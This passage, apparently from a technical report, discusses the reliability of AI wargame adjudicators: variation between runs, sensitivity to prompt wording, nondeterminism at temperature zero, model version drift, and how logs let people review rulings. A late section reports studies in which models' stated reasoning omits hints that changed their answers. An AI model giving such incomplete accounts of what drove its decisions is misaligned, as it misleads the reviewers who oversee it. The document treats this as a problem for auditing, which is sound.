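|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-rigid | 7.7 per cent | 4.4 per cent | 3.3 points (0.5 to 6.1) |
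| Free | 17.5 per cent | 14.7 per cent | 2.8 points (−0.5 to 5.9) |

Changing the model added about 3 points. The two models may disagree completely about three actions in every hundred or slightly about many more, or the difference may be due to chance. When Epstein calculated the intervals by a stricter method, leaving out one game at a time, both intervals included zero, so the data from nine games cannot confirm the difference.

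If an organiser ran each model once under free adjudication, 17.5 per cent of outcomes would differ between the two, but most of that difference would also appear between two runs of either model. Without repeat runs, the organiser might attribute too much of the difference to how the models assess the conflict. On this evidence, a designer who wants stable rulings should decide how much freedom to give the adjudicator before choosing the model.

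Epstein also compared calling Opus through a plain request with calling it through an agent session, which adds its own instructions and access to tools. The switch changed 5.0 per cent of outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 14.6 per cent under free adjudication, but he could not distinguish either change from noise. The numbers within the rulings did shift under free adjudication, where the agent session set an average difficulty of 11.7 with a modifier of 7.2, against 7.4 and 2.7 for the plain request. The higher difficulty and higher modifier nearly cancelled out, leaving average chances of success of about 75 and 77 per cent.

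### Forty changed outcomes and a steady pass rate

Replacing the rulebook with a panel of four models changed the outcomes of 40 of the 378 actions. Most of these changes cancelled out in the total, so the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279.

| Adjudicator | Successes | Outcomes changed from the rules | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
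| Panel | 279 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Free, Opus | 280 | 47 | 28 | 19 |
| Free, Gemini | 251 | 44 | 12 | 32 |
| Semi-rigid, Opus | 258 | 19 | 3 | 16 |
| Semi-rigid, Gemini | 279 | 18 | 13 | 5 |

The table shows Opus as run in the agent session. Which outcomes change matters a great deal to the players. If the panel's 24 new successes went to Blue and its 16 new failures to Red, the war could have a different winner even though the overall pass rate rose by only 2 points. An organiser who wants to know what a new adjudicator changes should compare the rulings one by one.

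The semi-rigid Opus row shows that an adjudicator can vary little between runs and still lean consistently in one direction. Opus changed few outcomes and was the most stable adjudicator on a second run, but 16 of its 19 changes went against the player.

Some of these changes are noise too. The rulebook never varies, so the change rate expected from noise alone is half the model's noise floor. Free Opus changed 12.4 per cent of the rulebook's outcomes, and noise alone would account for 7.9. The figures for free Gemini are 11.6 and 6.7. Epstein did not run the panel a second time, so nobody knows how many of its 40 changes would survive another run. When he removed one member at a time and took the median again, 3.8 per cent of outcomes changed. This shows that no single model dominated the panel, but not how stable the panel is, because the other members' rulings stayed the same.

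### Two warning signs that failed

Organisers would like to know which rulings are likely to change under a different adjudicator without running everything twice. Epstein predicted that they could use disagreement within the panel to identify these rulings, because hard cases should divide its members. He measured disagreement as the gap between the highest and lowest implied probability for each action.

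| Gap between panel members | Actions | Outcomes changed from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 points | 44 | 9.1 per cent |
| 15 to 35 points | 248 | 10.9 per cent |
| Over 35 points | 86 | 10.5 per cent |

The correlation between the gap and a changed outcome, meaning one that differed from the rulebook's, was only 0.02. Sending only the divided rulings to a human umpire would therefore have missed most of the changes. The gap might still predict which rulings the panel would change on a second run, but this has not been tested. An analyst may also want to report the gap as a measure of how far the members disagreed.

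No panel member used the option to abstain in 1,511 individual rulings. The lowest confidence score was 0.56, well above the cut-off of 0.4, and the average was 0.76. A procedure that refers unsure rulings to a person would therefore have referred none of them, even though rerunning a free adjudicator in the same exercise changed about one outcome in seven. Epstein suggests forcing the models to consider abstaining, but notes that they might then abstain merely to comply. A designer could check this by removing a necessary fact from the briefings for some actions and seeing whether the model abstains on those actions but not on the others.

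### What the experiment leaves open

All the figures come from one exercise, and the same actions recur in several of its games, so the 378 actions provide less evidence than 378 independent ones would. Epstein did repeat runs with only two models. He used the providers' default settings without recording them and did not pin the model versions. Gemini was a preview version that its developer could change at any time.

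The second runs took place six weeks after the first, so the noise floor could include the effect of a model update. That can't be the main explanation for free Opus, because the software mistakenly started each Opus repeat twice on the same day. Every pair of the three runs, including the same-day pair, differed on at least 14.3 per cent of outcomes. The same-day runs were not fully independent, because each received some of the other's earlier rulings.

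Epstein founded the consultancy whose engine he tested, and the firm could profit from wider use of these methods. Another team should repeat the experiment on a different game. A repeat would still measure only how much rulings change, because the exercise has no correct answers to compare them with.

### Some rulings are much less stable than others

Research on AI judges, which are models that grade text, suggests that instability varies widely between questions, which an average noise floor does not show. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. Each model was unanimous on at least eight questions, but on eight others more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority. The type of question explained about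 31 per cent of the variation in stability, and the choice between the two models explained almost none.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) also reports that a judge's consistency depends on the task. When its judges checked summaries, most agreed poorly with themselves over three runs, and only Qwen 3 came close to the usual threshold for good agreement. Agreement was even lower on open-ended conversations, where Qwen 3, again the most consistent, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3 per cent of cases.

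If wargame rulings follow this pattern, an adjudicator might always give the same answer on whether a convoy can use an intact road, but answer almost at random on whether a governor changes sides. Repeating rulings would show this. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the 50-run majority 86.6 per cent of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90 per cent and 11 runs to 95. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90 per cent, and even 50 did not reliably reach 95. An organiser could run an important ruling a few times, accept it if the answers agree, and ask an umpire to review it if they don't. Taking the median of the odds makes more sense than voting on success or failure, because a vote can turn a 51 per cent chance into a certainty.

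### Rewording the prompt

Because the prompt is part of the AI adjudicator, an organiser who tidies its wording between games may change the rulings without meaning to. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 25 AI judges and 880 items. Each judge saw an item twice under one wording and twice under another that asked for the same thing, such as whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". The study compared each judge's consistency across the two wordings with its consistency on identical prompts, so that ordinary noise would not count as sensitivity to wording.

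Rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated a summary from 1 to 5, by 6 points when they answered yes or no about a fact, and by 3 to 5 points when they chose between two texts. The drops of 3 to 5 points did not meet the researchers' threshold once they allowed for similarities between models from the same company. Setting odds is more like rating than choosing, so the 18-point drop may be the most relevant to wargames, though the study did not test rulings.

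A model can be repeatable and still depend on the wording of the prompt. Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, gave every summary the same rating when the prompt stayed the same, but changed a third of its ratings when the prompt changed. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer model, agreement fell by 6 points. Noise can hide this sensitivity, because when a judge often contradicts itself on the same prompt, changing the prompt may reduce its agreement only slightly. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results from any judge that agrees with itself less than 90 per cent of the time. Epstein's free adjudicators agreed with themselves on 84 to 86 per cent of outcomes, so they would not meet that standard.

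Smaller tests also found that verdicts changed with the prompt. Yagubyan's judges reached a different majority verdict under equivalent prompts in 5 of 20 cases. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a modified prompt changed 24 of one model's 299 verdicts. That test compared a single run under each prompt, so the 24 changes include the model's ordinary variation between runs.

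In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The models answered in free text, and software scored how much pairs of answers differed in meaning. Given the same prompt, GPT-4 proposed withdrawing a disabled destroyer for repairs in one answer, and in another proposed spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares against harassing vessels. Even with random word choice switched off, 20 rewordings of the prompt produced answers that differed in substance.

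The models in that study were advisers and are now long out of date. Two different pieces of advice can both be sensible, but an adjudicator that gives the same action two different chances of success is inconsistent. The study is still useful for its comparison of rewording and randomness, which showed that removing one source of variation does not remove the other.

Players also write part of the prompt, and they have a motive to choose wording that gets them a favorable ruling. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* measures this kind of influence by comparing the model's decision with a human's on the same underlying action.

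### Long game histories

By turn six, the prompt may contain five turns of moves, results and reasons. Epstein's adjudicators received their own earlier rulings from the same run, so a slightly different ruling on turn one could affect turn four even though the players' moves were frozen. His noise floors include both this effect and the fresh randomness in each ruling. An organiser could separate the two by saving one history and submitting the same action with it many times, then repeating the test with histories from other runs.

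Following its own earlier rulings can make the model more consistent within a game, but it can also make separate runs diverge, because each run sets different precedents. Players in one room need the first ruling on a crane to guide the second, while an analyst comparing 20 runs may prefer to give every run the same written precedents at the start.

Length alone may make rulings less stable. Epstein cites LongJudgeBench, a 2026 test in which AI judges gave unstable verdicts on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Two teams' ten-page plans could easily be that long together. The test did not separate the causes of the instability, so it can't show that length was responsible.

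In December 2023, GPT-4 played the US side in a Taiwan crisis game described in *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024). It ignored some questions in its prompts and largely kept the priorities it had set at the start, while the human team changed theirs. This may point to another problem with adjudicators, but it is weak evidence about today's models because GPT-4 was a player, and in only one game. A designer can test a current model by requesting the same ruling with a short history and again with several irrelevant turns added, then checking that the odds stay the same.

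### Sampling settings

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks the next piece of text. Suppose the model gives one continuation a probability of 60 per cent and the only alternative 40 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the software has a 60 per cent chance of picking the likelier continuation. That chance rises to 69 per cent at 0.5 and 88 per cent at 0.2, and at 0 the software always picks the likelier continuation.

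Lowering the temperature reduces variation between repeated rulings but usually does not eliminate it. In Yagubyan's test, a temperature of 0 cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for one model and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for the other. On one question, half the verdicts still differed from the most common one. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays three times each. Eleven of the models were still available for a test at temperature 0, which removed between 38 and 100 per cent of the variation between their repeated scores. Only one became completely repeatable. Each model's average strictness changed by at most 9 points on a scale of 1,000.

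Temperature 0 also hides close calls. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards letting the governor defect will give the same answer almost every time, as will one that leans 99 to 1. Repeated runs at a higher temperature would show the difference. An organiser can use a low temperature for the ruling that players receive and several runs at the normal temperature to find out how firm that ruling is.

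### Why temperature 0 still varies

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained most of the remaining variation. The company sent a Qwen model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

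The cause lies in how the server does its arithmetic:

1. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can affect the sum. Adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.
2. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch.
3. The size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds the numbers for each request.
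4. The tiny differences that result can tip the choice between two almost equally likely words.
5. Every later word depends on the one before, so the rest of the answer may change.

A ruling can depend on how busy the provider's server is when the organiser submits the request. The organiser can't see or repeat the other requests the server is handling at the time.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower. A test batch that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent in SGLang, a program for running models on one's own machines. In a wargame, that would turn a 30-second wait into about 40 seconds, a delay worth accepting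 for a ruling that an analyst can reproduce.

SGLang also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, so even a run at a higher temperature can be repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes a seed from batch-invariant software, which makes the arithmetic repeatable. Above temperature 0, an organiser needs both to repeat a run.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on the same hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models in 12 runtime configurations and notes that users often can't control the hardware. If a wargaming centre moves its adjudicator to a new type of graphics processor, it should rerun its test rulings.

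### When the model changes

Providers replace models, and a name such as "latest" may refer to a different model next month. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays. The average score changed in all five pairs, and whether it rose or fell was unpredictable.

| Change of version | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
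| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Two successive Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so an organiser can't predict the next shift from the last one. If a similar update lowered every chance of success by 13 points halfway through a series of games, the later teams would fail more often with the same plans, and an analyst might blame their tactics.

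These versions were openly numbered, so the results show how much an update can matter, not how often providers update models silently. To detect silent changes, Sunkavalli had every model re-score the same 12 essays during the study. All 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed because the provider had restricted access to it, so that model has no scores for the English half of the study. A wargame series could lose its adjudicator in the same way.

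Fixed test cases are also good for detecting changes in behaviour. Re-scoring 20 essays under both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. An organiser could keep a similar set of actions with saved prompts, have the adjudicator rule on them before each game, and compare the odds with those from the first day. A free adjudicator would need a larger set than a semi-rigid one because its rulings vary more at random, which makes small shifts harder to detect.

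### What low temperature and pinned versions can fix

Pinning a version means requesting one dated release instead of whatever the provider currently offers. It prevents a planned upgrade from changing the rulings, but the provider can still change the software and hardware that run the model, or withdraw the release. Downloading an open-weight model and running it locally gives the organiser control over all of these. The organiser may have to accept a weaker model, since the best ones are available only through their developers.

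The same prompt should return the same ruling every time if the adjudicator runs on a local copy of the model with a fixed seed, batch-invariant software and unchanged hardware. An analyst can then reproduce a disputed ruling exactly, and a designer who changes one sentence of the prompt can attribute any difference in the ruling to that change.

An adjudicator that always gives the same ruling on the same prompt can still treat similar cases differently. Blue's crane repair on turn two and Red's on turn four produce different prompts because the names, arguments and histories differ. The adjudicator could give Blue 60 per cent and Red 35, and repeat those odds on every run. Rerunning the prompts would not reveal the unequal treatment, so the organiser has to change something that should not matter, such as swapping the names of the two sides or the order of the arguments, and see whether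 the odds change.

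## What a log must hold for a ruling to be defended

An adjudication log keeps the exact prompt given to the model, the ruling, the reasons, the dice rolls and any change a person made. An organiser needs the exact prompt to swap the two sides' names and ask the model again.

A log serves players who want to know why their plan failed, reviewers who want to judge whether the ruling was sound, and analysts who may want to reproduce it. A two-sentence explanation may satisfy the Blue players, but it doesn't contain enough information to reproduce the ruling.

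Booth's rule of thumb is to use AI adjudication only when the stakes are moderate, the work is time-consuming and somebody can review it. She also warns that AI cannot take responsibility for its actions, which is a good reason for the log to name the person who answers for each ruling.

### Explaining a ruling to the players

In an essay in *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), a study by the US research organisation CNA of how wargames go wrong, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College describes a common failure. Umpires who are short of time tell Blue its losses and new positions but not the reasons, which they may not know themselves, so Blue has to guess why its forces did badly. Rubel does not accept this as a simulation of the fog of war, because the reasons are missing through haste and not by design. An analyst who studies Blue's next decisions may learn only how people behave after a poor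 briefing.

A true explanation can also mislead by leaving out a reason. Suppose the rules bar Red's fuel convoy for two reasons: the bridge is down and the trucks have no escort. The model's explanation includes only the bridge, so Red uses a turn to repair it, sends the convoy again and gets a second rejection. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested explanations from 20 language models, using seven sets of fixed rules on matters such as public housing and access to computer systems. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the decision. When several rules applied, explanations from the most advanced models passed in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, and those from small open models in 23 to 70 per cent. When a decision had four or more independent reasons, the advanced models' explanations passed in 84 per cent of cases on average.

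Checking whether the explanation is true does not catch this, because the explanation is true. When Arunkumar V asked AI judges whether the reasons were correct, they separated good explanations from bad ones only slightly better than guessing. The best judge did very well when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Telling the model to name every rule behind the refusal raised the pass rate of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. If a wargame's rules are in code, the software can give the model the full list of broken rules.

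A wargame adjudicator sometimes cannot tell players the full reason for a ruling. If the convoy also failed because a hidden Blue patrol was watching the road, telling Red would reveal the patrol. The log should therefore hold the full reason and, separately, the exact text each side received.

### Letting a reviewer check it

Rubel also discusses the "hand wave", in which umpires let events break the game's rules. His example is an umpire who assumes that a Marine brigade can join up with its equipment at sea, although nobody has shown that it can. Rubel accepts some hand waves, for instance in a game about equipment that doesn't exist yet, as long as somebody keeps track of the assumptions. Otherwise the assumptions end up in the report unnoticed, and senior readers are unlikely to spot them.

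His "simple, if not easy" remedy is for the game director to insist that umpires record the main assumptions behind each assessment. An analyst can then trace an event back to the assumptions behind it and decide whether a conclusion still stands. Slides by Dstl (2023) describe a similar problem in matrix games, where poor records of the adjudicator's judgements make it hard to tell afterwards why things happened and how easily they could have gone differently.

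An assumption built into software can go unnoticed for years. Rubel recalls a college game in which Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the simulation gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night, a figure from before night-vision equipment. If a log records which rule, and which version of it, was used for each ruling, a reviewer who finds such an error can list every ruling it affected.

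An AI adjudicator also makes an assumption whenever its prompt leaves out a fact, so the reviewer needs a record of both the full game state and the part the model received.

### Running a ruling again

An analyst can re-run a ruling from the stored output without calling the model again, and the result is the same every time. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) saved every model call, which let its researchers regenerate all their published numbers without paying for new calls. They also recorded which model each general name referred to in July 2026. For example, "gemini-flash-latest" referred to Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a wargame, stored outputs let an analyst change one entry in the rules and see which past actions would have ended differently on the same rolls.

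The alternative is to send the stored prompt to the model again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a model call as the only step that may not give the same result when rerun, so it saves the output and reports how often a new call leads to the same action.

With a hosted model, the log can narrow down the cause of a difference but can't always identify it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that a provider may change the model itself, how it splits text into tokens, its default instructions and the software that runs it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to report the model version, configuration and date, and to archive the raw outputs. It also mentions OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a code for the set-up behind the model. An analyst who saw two different fingerprints would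 know that the set-up had changed, but not what effect the change had.

### One complete entry

The log entry below covers Blue's attempt to cross a strait in 40 fishing boats, the example used earlier for written ruling criteria. The versions, times and file names are invented. The last column shows who needs each field and why: players to understand the ruling, a reviewer to check it, or an analyst to re-run it.

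| Field | Entry | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Game 3, turn 4, action 7, 10:42 | All three |
| Action as submitted | Blue: "Carry an infantry company across the strait tonight in our 40 fishing boats." For: the boats go out every night; the skippers know the strait; the crews are experienced; the boats are under contract. Against: the soldiers have never landed from small boats; the beaches are mined. | All three |
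| State before | Company and boats in Blue's harbour. Red patrols in the strait. Red's ban on night fishing in force since turn 3. | Check, re-run |
| Facts and earlier rulings in the prompt | Briefing on night fishing and on the company's training. Hire of the boats, turn 2. One point to Red for local pilots, turn 3. | Check, re-run |
| Rule and prompt versions | Rulebook 1.3, ferry crossing, 45 per cent; umpire 2 approved its use for fishing boats. Ruling criteria 2.0. Prompt 7, full text in file 3-4-7a. | Check, re-run |
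| Model and settings | Local open-weight model, release of 14 September 2026. Temperature 0, seed 4417. | Check, re-run |
| Calling software | Version 0.9 with batch-invariant arithmetic, graphics processor type B. One plain request, no tools, no retries. | Check, re-run |
| Full output | Reasoning text and reply, file 3-4-7b | Check, re-run |
| Stated reason | +2 for surprise, because Red's patrols ignore boats that go out every night. +1 for the skippers, as for Red's pilots. −1 for lack of landing training. 0 for the other arguments, which repeat a point, are already in the starting odds or have no support. | Explanation, check |
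| Model's ruling and confidence | 55 per cent, 10 or more on the die. Medium confidence, because a fishing boat is only roughly like a ferry. | Explanation, check |
| Human change and reason | 10:49. Red pointed to its ban on night fishing. Umpire 2 accepted the challenge and removed the 2 points for surprise. Final chance 45 per cent, 12 or more on the die. | All three |
| Die roll | 10:51. Rolled 11, failure. | All three |
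| State after | Company and boats back in Blue's harbour. Red knows about the attempt. | All three |
| Text sent to both sides | "Red's patrols noticed the boats because of the ban on night fishing. The boats turned back." | Explanation, check |

The roll of 11 would have succeeded at the model's 55 per cent, so the umpire's change decided the crossing. The times show that the umpire changed the odds before anyone rolled. Without them, Blue might suspect that the umpire saw the 11 before changing the odds.

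The entry also shows where the error came from. The ban is in the game state but not in the prompt, so the fault lies in the software that selects facts for the model. If the prompt had included the ban, the error would have been the model's failure to apply it. These errors need different repairs, and a reviewer could not tell them apart from a log that contained only the model's reason.

The log should also keep failed calls and retries. If it held only the final reply, nobody could rule out that an organiser had kept asking until the model gave a convenient answer.

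### Counting the rulings behind a finding

With a log, an analyst can count how many rulings each conclusion depends on. Epstein did this for the four published findings of his exercise about AI agents that broke into a company's servers. Each finding was an event that occurred in some of the nine games. Two of the events required a running score to reach a threshold, so many rulings contributed to them. The other two required one particular action to succeed.

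| Finding | Rulings behind it, of 378 | Games in which it occurred, as published | AI adjudicators that changed this number | Second runs that changed the adjudicator's own number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parties adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| The lab gives outside investigators access | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| The next generation of agents resumes the work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
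| The investigators name a weakness they share with the sceptics | 11 | 8 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 |

The finding about the next generation of agents was the least stable. It occurred in six to nine games, depending on the adjudicator, and the number changed for every adjudicator that Epstein ran twice. The number for the finding supported by 190 rulings changed only once, when a second run of free Gemini produced it in eight games instead of nine.

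Small counts are risky because one changed ruling can alter a finding. If a finding depends on one ruling per game, and a second run of the adjudicator changes 15 per cent of outcomes, roughly the noise floor under free adjudication, the chance that at least one of nine games changes is 1 − 0.85⁹, or 77 per cent. If the noise floor is 3 per cent, the chance falls to 24 per cent. When many rulings contribute to a running score, one changed outcome seldom matters and several may cancel out, unless most of them go the same way and the score is close to the threshold.

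The number of rulings behind a finding is only a guide to its stability, since the finding with 11 rulings moved less than the one with 15. How close the rolls were also matters, because an action that beat its target by ten would still succeed under almost any second ruling. Epstein presents the link between the number of rulings and stability as a hypothesis drawn from four findings. Even so, a sponsor who reads that Blue cannot hold a port should know whether that conclusion depends on two rulings or fifty.

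### Rebuilding the recorded games first

Epstein's software must reproduce the recorded games before it compares adjudicators. Using only the logs, it applies the original rulings and calculates every resource on every turn of all nine games, along with the four findings. If anything differs from the record, the software reports no results.

Suppose the log did not record that a successful inspection takes five points from the regulator's budget. The rebuilt totals would then be wrong under any adjudicator, and the analyst might blame the new adjudicator for a difference caused by the omission. The check reveals the omission because the original rulings also fail to reproduce the original totals.

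Organisers could run the same check after the first turn of a rehearsal, while they can still add a missing field. A match confirms that the records and the arithmetic are complete, but not that the rulings were right, because a bad ruling can also be reproduced exactly.

### An adjudication statement

Most readers will never open the log. For them Epstein proposes a short "adjudication statement" in the published report. He wrote it mainly for tests in which one AI system grades another, but it suits a wargame with few changes:

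1. **Method.** How the adjudicator rules, how far it may depart from the rules, whether it may abstain and how abstentions count.
2. **Adjudicator.** The dated model version, provider, settings and calling software, including how the software handles retries, refusals and unreadable replies.
3. **Criteria.** The full text, and the order in which the adjudicator saw the actions.
4. **Agreement.** How far the members of a panel agreed or, for a single adjudicator, the share of rulings that change when another developer's model rules on the same actions.
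5. **Share.** How much of the final score, or of the variation in results, comes from the adjudicator.
6. **Human audit.** How many rulings people checked, who they were and how often they disagreed.
7. **Rulings behind each conclusion.** The count described above.
8. **Noise floor.** The figure from a repeat run.

Epstein is too optimistic in saying that organisers can fill in everything except the noise floor from records they already keep. The fourth item may require a second model to rule on every action, and the sixth requires people to read rulings. His own statement is incomplete because the versions and settings were not recorded and no human audit has taken place. These gaps are a good reason to draft the statement before the game, when an organiser can still start keeping the missing records.

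### How far to trust the stated reason

Players and reviewers will rely heavily on the model's stated reason for a ruling, but that reason may not describe what produced the ruling. Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are accurate by adding a hint to a question. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

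The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 such cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. These figures depend a good deal on the method. A second scoring method gave 82.6 per cent overall. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of hints here but only 39 per cent in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints in the newer test. Both experiments found that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but neither gives a rate that would apply to wargame rulings.

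When the hint was a claim that the model had already chosen the wrong answer in an earlier conversation, the model's reasoning mentioned this influence in only 35.5 per cent of cases. Adjudicators see something very similar in every game when the prompt includes their earlier rulings. A model might give Blue's crane repair 60 per cent mainly because it gave 60 last time, then write a paragraph about the crew's skill. The organisers may want it to follow precedent, but the log has to list the earlier rulings that the prompt contained, because the reviewer can't rely on the model to mention their influence.

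The final answer reveals less than the reasoning text that many models write first. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint. In 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases, these words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. A log should therefore keep the reasoning text whenever the provider releases it, although in 11.8 per cent of cases neither text mentioned the hint.

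A stated reason can also mention a factor that had little effect on the ruling. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers changed the facts of a decision and asked the model again. When a probability was increased, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92 to 97 per cent of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30 per cent of cases. Keeping the same decision can be reasonable, but someone who read only the explanations would probably overestimate how much the probability mattered.

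*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2025 suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. The reasoning logged for a ruling that combines several rules and distances might therefore be more faithful than the reasoning logged for a guess about a governor's loyalty, though nobody has tested this on wargame rulings.

Organisers can also require the model to record its evidence before it rules. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small models compare pairs of summaries with the same content but different labels for who had written them. When the false labels shown first were replaced with the true ones, models using the ordinary method changed their verdict in 76 to 85 per cent of cases. Asking them to consider set criteria first made almost no difference. The rate fell to between 5 and 22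 per cent when the models had to write notes with quotations, could not edit them, and scored the summaries from those notes alone. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently. Still, an adjudicator could easily work this way, listing the facts that bear on the crossing before it assigns any points.

### What a reviewer can do with a reason

A reviewer can check a ruling's stated reason against the rules and facts, whatever produced the ruling, but only if the reason is specific. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), three language models explained a fault detector's decisions. The two smaller models quoted a measurement in about 15 per cent of explanations, and the largest did so in 65 per cent. An organiser can require each reason to cite a numbered fact or rule, and have software confirm that the number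 exists.

Such a check can still pass a bad ruling. In the same experiment, 1,296 of 1,300 explanations met the rules set for them, including those for 26 incidents in which the detector had made the wrong decision and the models explained it as instructed. The reviewer has to check both that the cited facts are real and that they support the ruling.

If the log stores the full prompt, a reviewer can test whether the stated reason for a ruling affected it. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) asks a model to choose between candidates and name a fact that a rejected one lacks, then adds that fact and asks again. Suppose an adjudicator gives a port repair a 25 per cent chance of success "because Blue has no tugs". A reviewer can add two tugs to the stored prompt and request several rulings with and without them, since the odds may vary between runs of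 the same prompt. If the odds rise with the tugs, the tugs mattered. If they stay at 25 per cent, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete, perhaps because a second problem kept the odds low.

### Cost, secrecy and privacy

Logs take up little storage. An Opus ruling in Epstein's test averaged about 3,000 tokens of output, so 42 rulings would take up roughly half a megabyte, and even long prompts would add only a few more megabytes. Checking by machine is cheap. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 examine 10,276 pieces of reasoning, about half a cent each.

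The main constraint is reviewers' time. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about nine minutes to read 3,000 tokens, and more than six hours to read that much for every action in a 42-action game. Most organisers will therefore have to rely on a sample.

A log of a classified game combines plans, positions and intelligence that the organisers may otherwise keep apart, so it needs at least the highest classification of anything in it. The same rule applies to the prompts, so organisers cannot send them to an ordinary commercial service but can use an approved local model instead. *Wargame Pathologies* tells organisers to ask how they will store the data, who will have access and what limits apply to its release.

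If the log is classified, outsiders can still read the adjudication statement once the organisers have removed anything secret from the criteria. The organisers can also publish a hash of the log, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. Years later, a reviewer with clearance could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had edited the log since the hash was published, though a match wouldn't show that the entries were true when written.

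A detailed log can conflict with players' privacy. According to *Wargame Pathologies*, most professional military games have a policy of not attributing remarks to individuals, because players may behave differently if they know who will read the report. A word-for-word record of every plan makes that policy harder to keep. The log can identify players by role, with the game director keeping the list of names, but in a small game everyone knows who played each role. Umpires must remain identifiable so that somebody can find out who changed a ruling. Organisers should tell players before the game what the log records and who may read it, because a lieutenant who learns afterwards that an admiral has read every rejected plan will probably submit safer ones next time.

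## Whether consistent rulings are correct, and the case for proof before use

An AI adjudicator can give the same ruling every time, log each one, and still be wrong. Suppose trials show that a convoy has a 30 per cent chance of getting through a minefield. Adjudicator A puts the chance at 60 per cent on every run, while Adjudicator B puts it at 20, 30 or 40 per cent, each equally often. A would pass a test that checks only whether rulings repeat, even though its estimate is always 30 percentage points too high and B's is never off by more than 10.

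Statisticians separate the two kinds of error:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average ruling and the right figure, and variance measures how widely the rulings scatter around their own average. Mean squared error is bias squared plus variance, which gives 30² + 0 = 900 for A and 0 + 67 = 67 for B. Repeat runs estimate only the variance, and a low temperature or a pinned model version reduces only that. An organiser who chose by variance alone would pick A, which has the larger error.

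The formula needs a correct figure, and many rulings don't have one. Nobody has run trials, for example, on whether a provincial governor changes sides. We can ask only that such a ruling respect the facts of the game and that its odds fall within the range informed people would defend. A consistent adjudicator can fail that test too, for instance by always giving a small bribe a 95 per cent chance of winning over a loyal governor.

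### Agreement between judges

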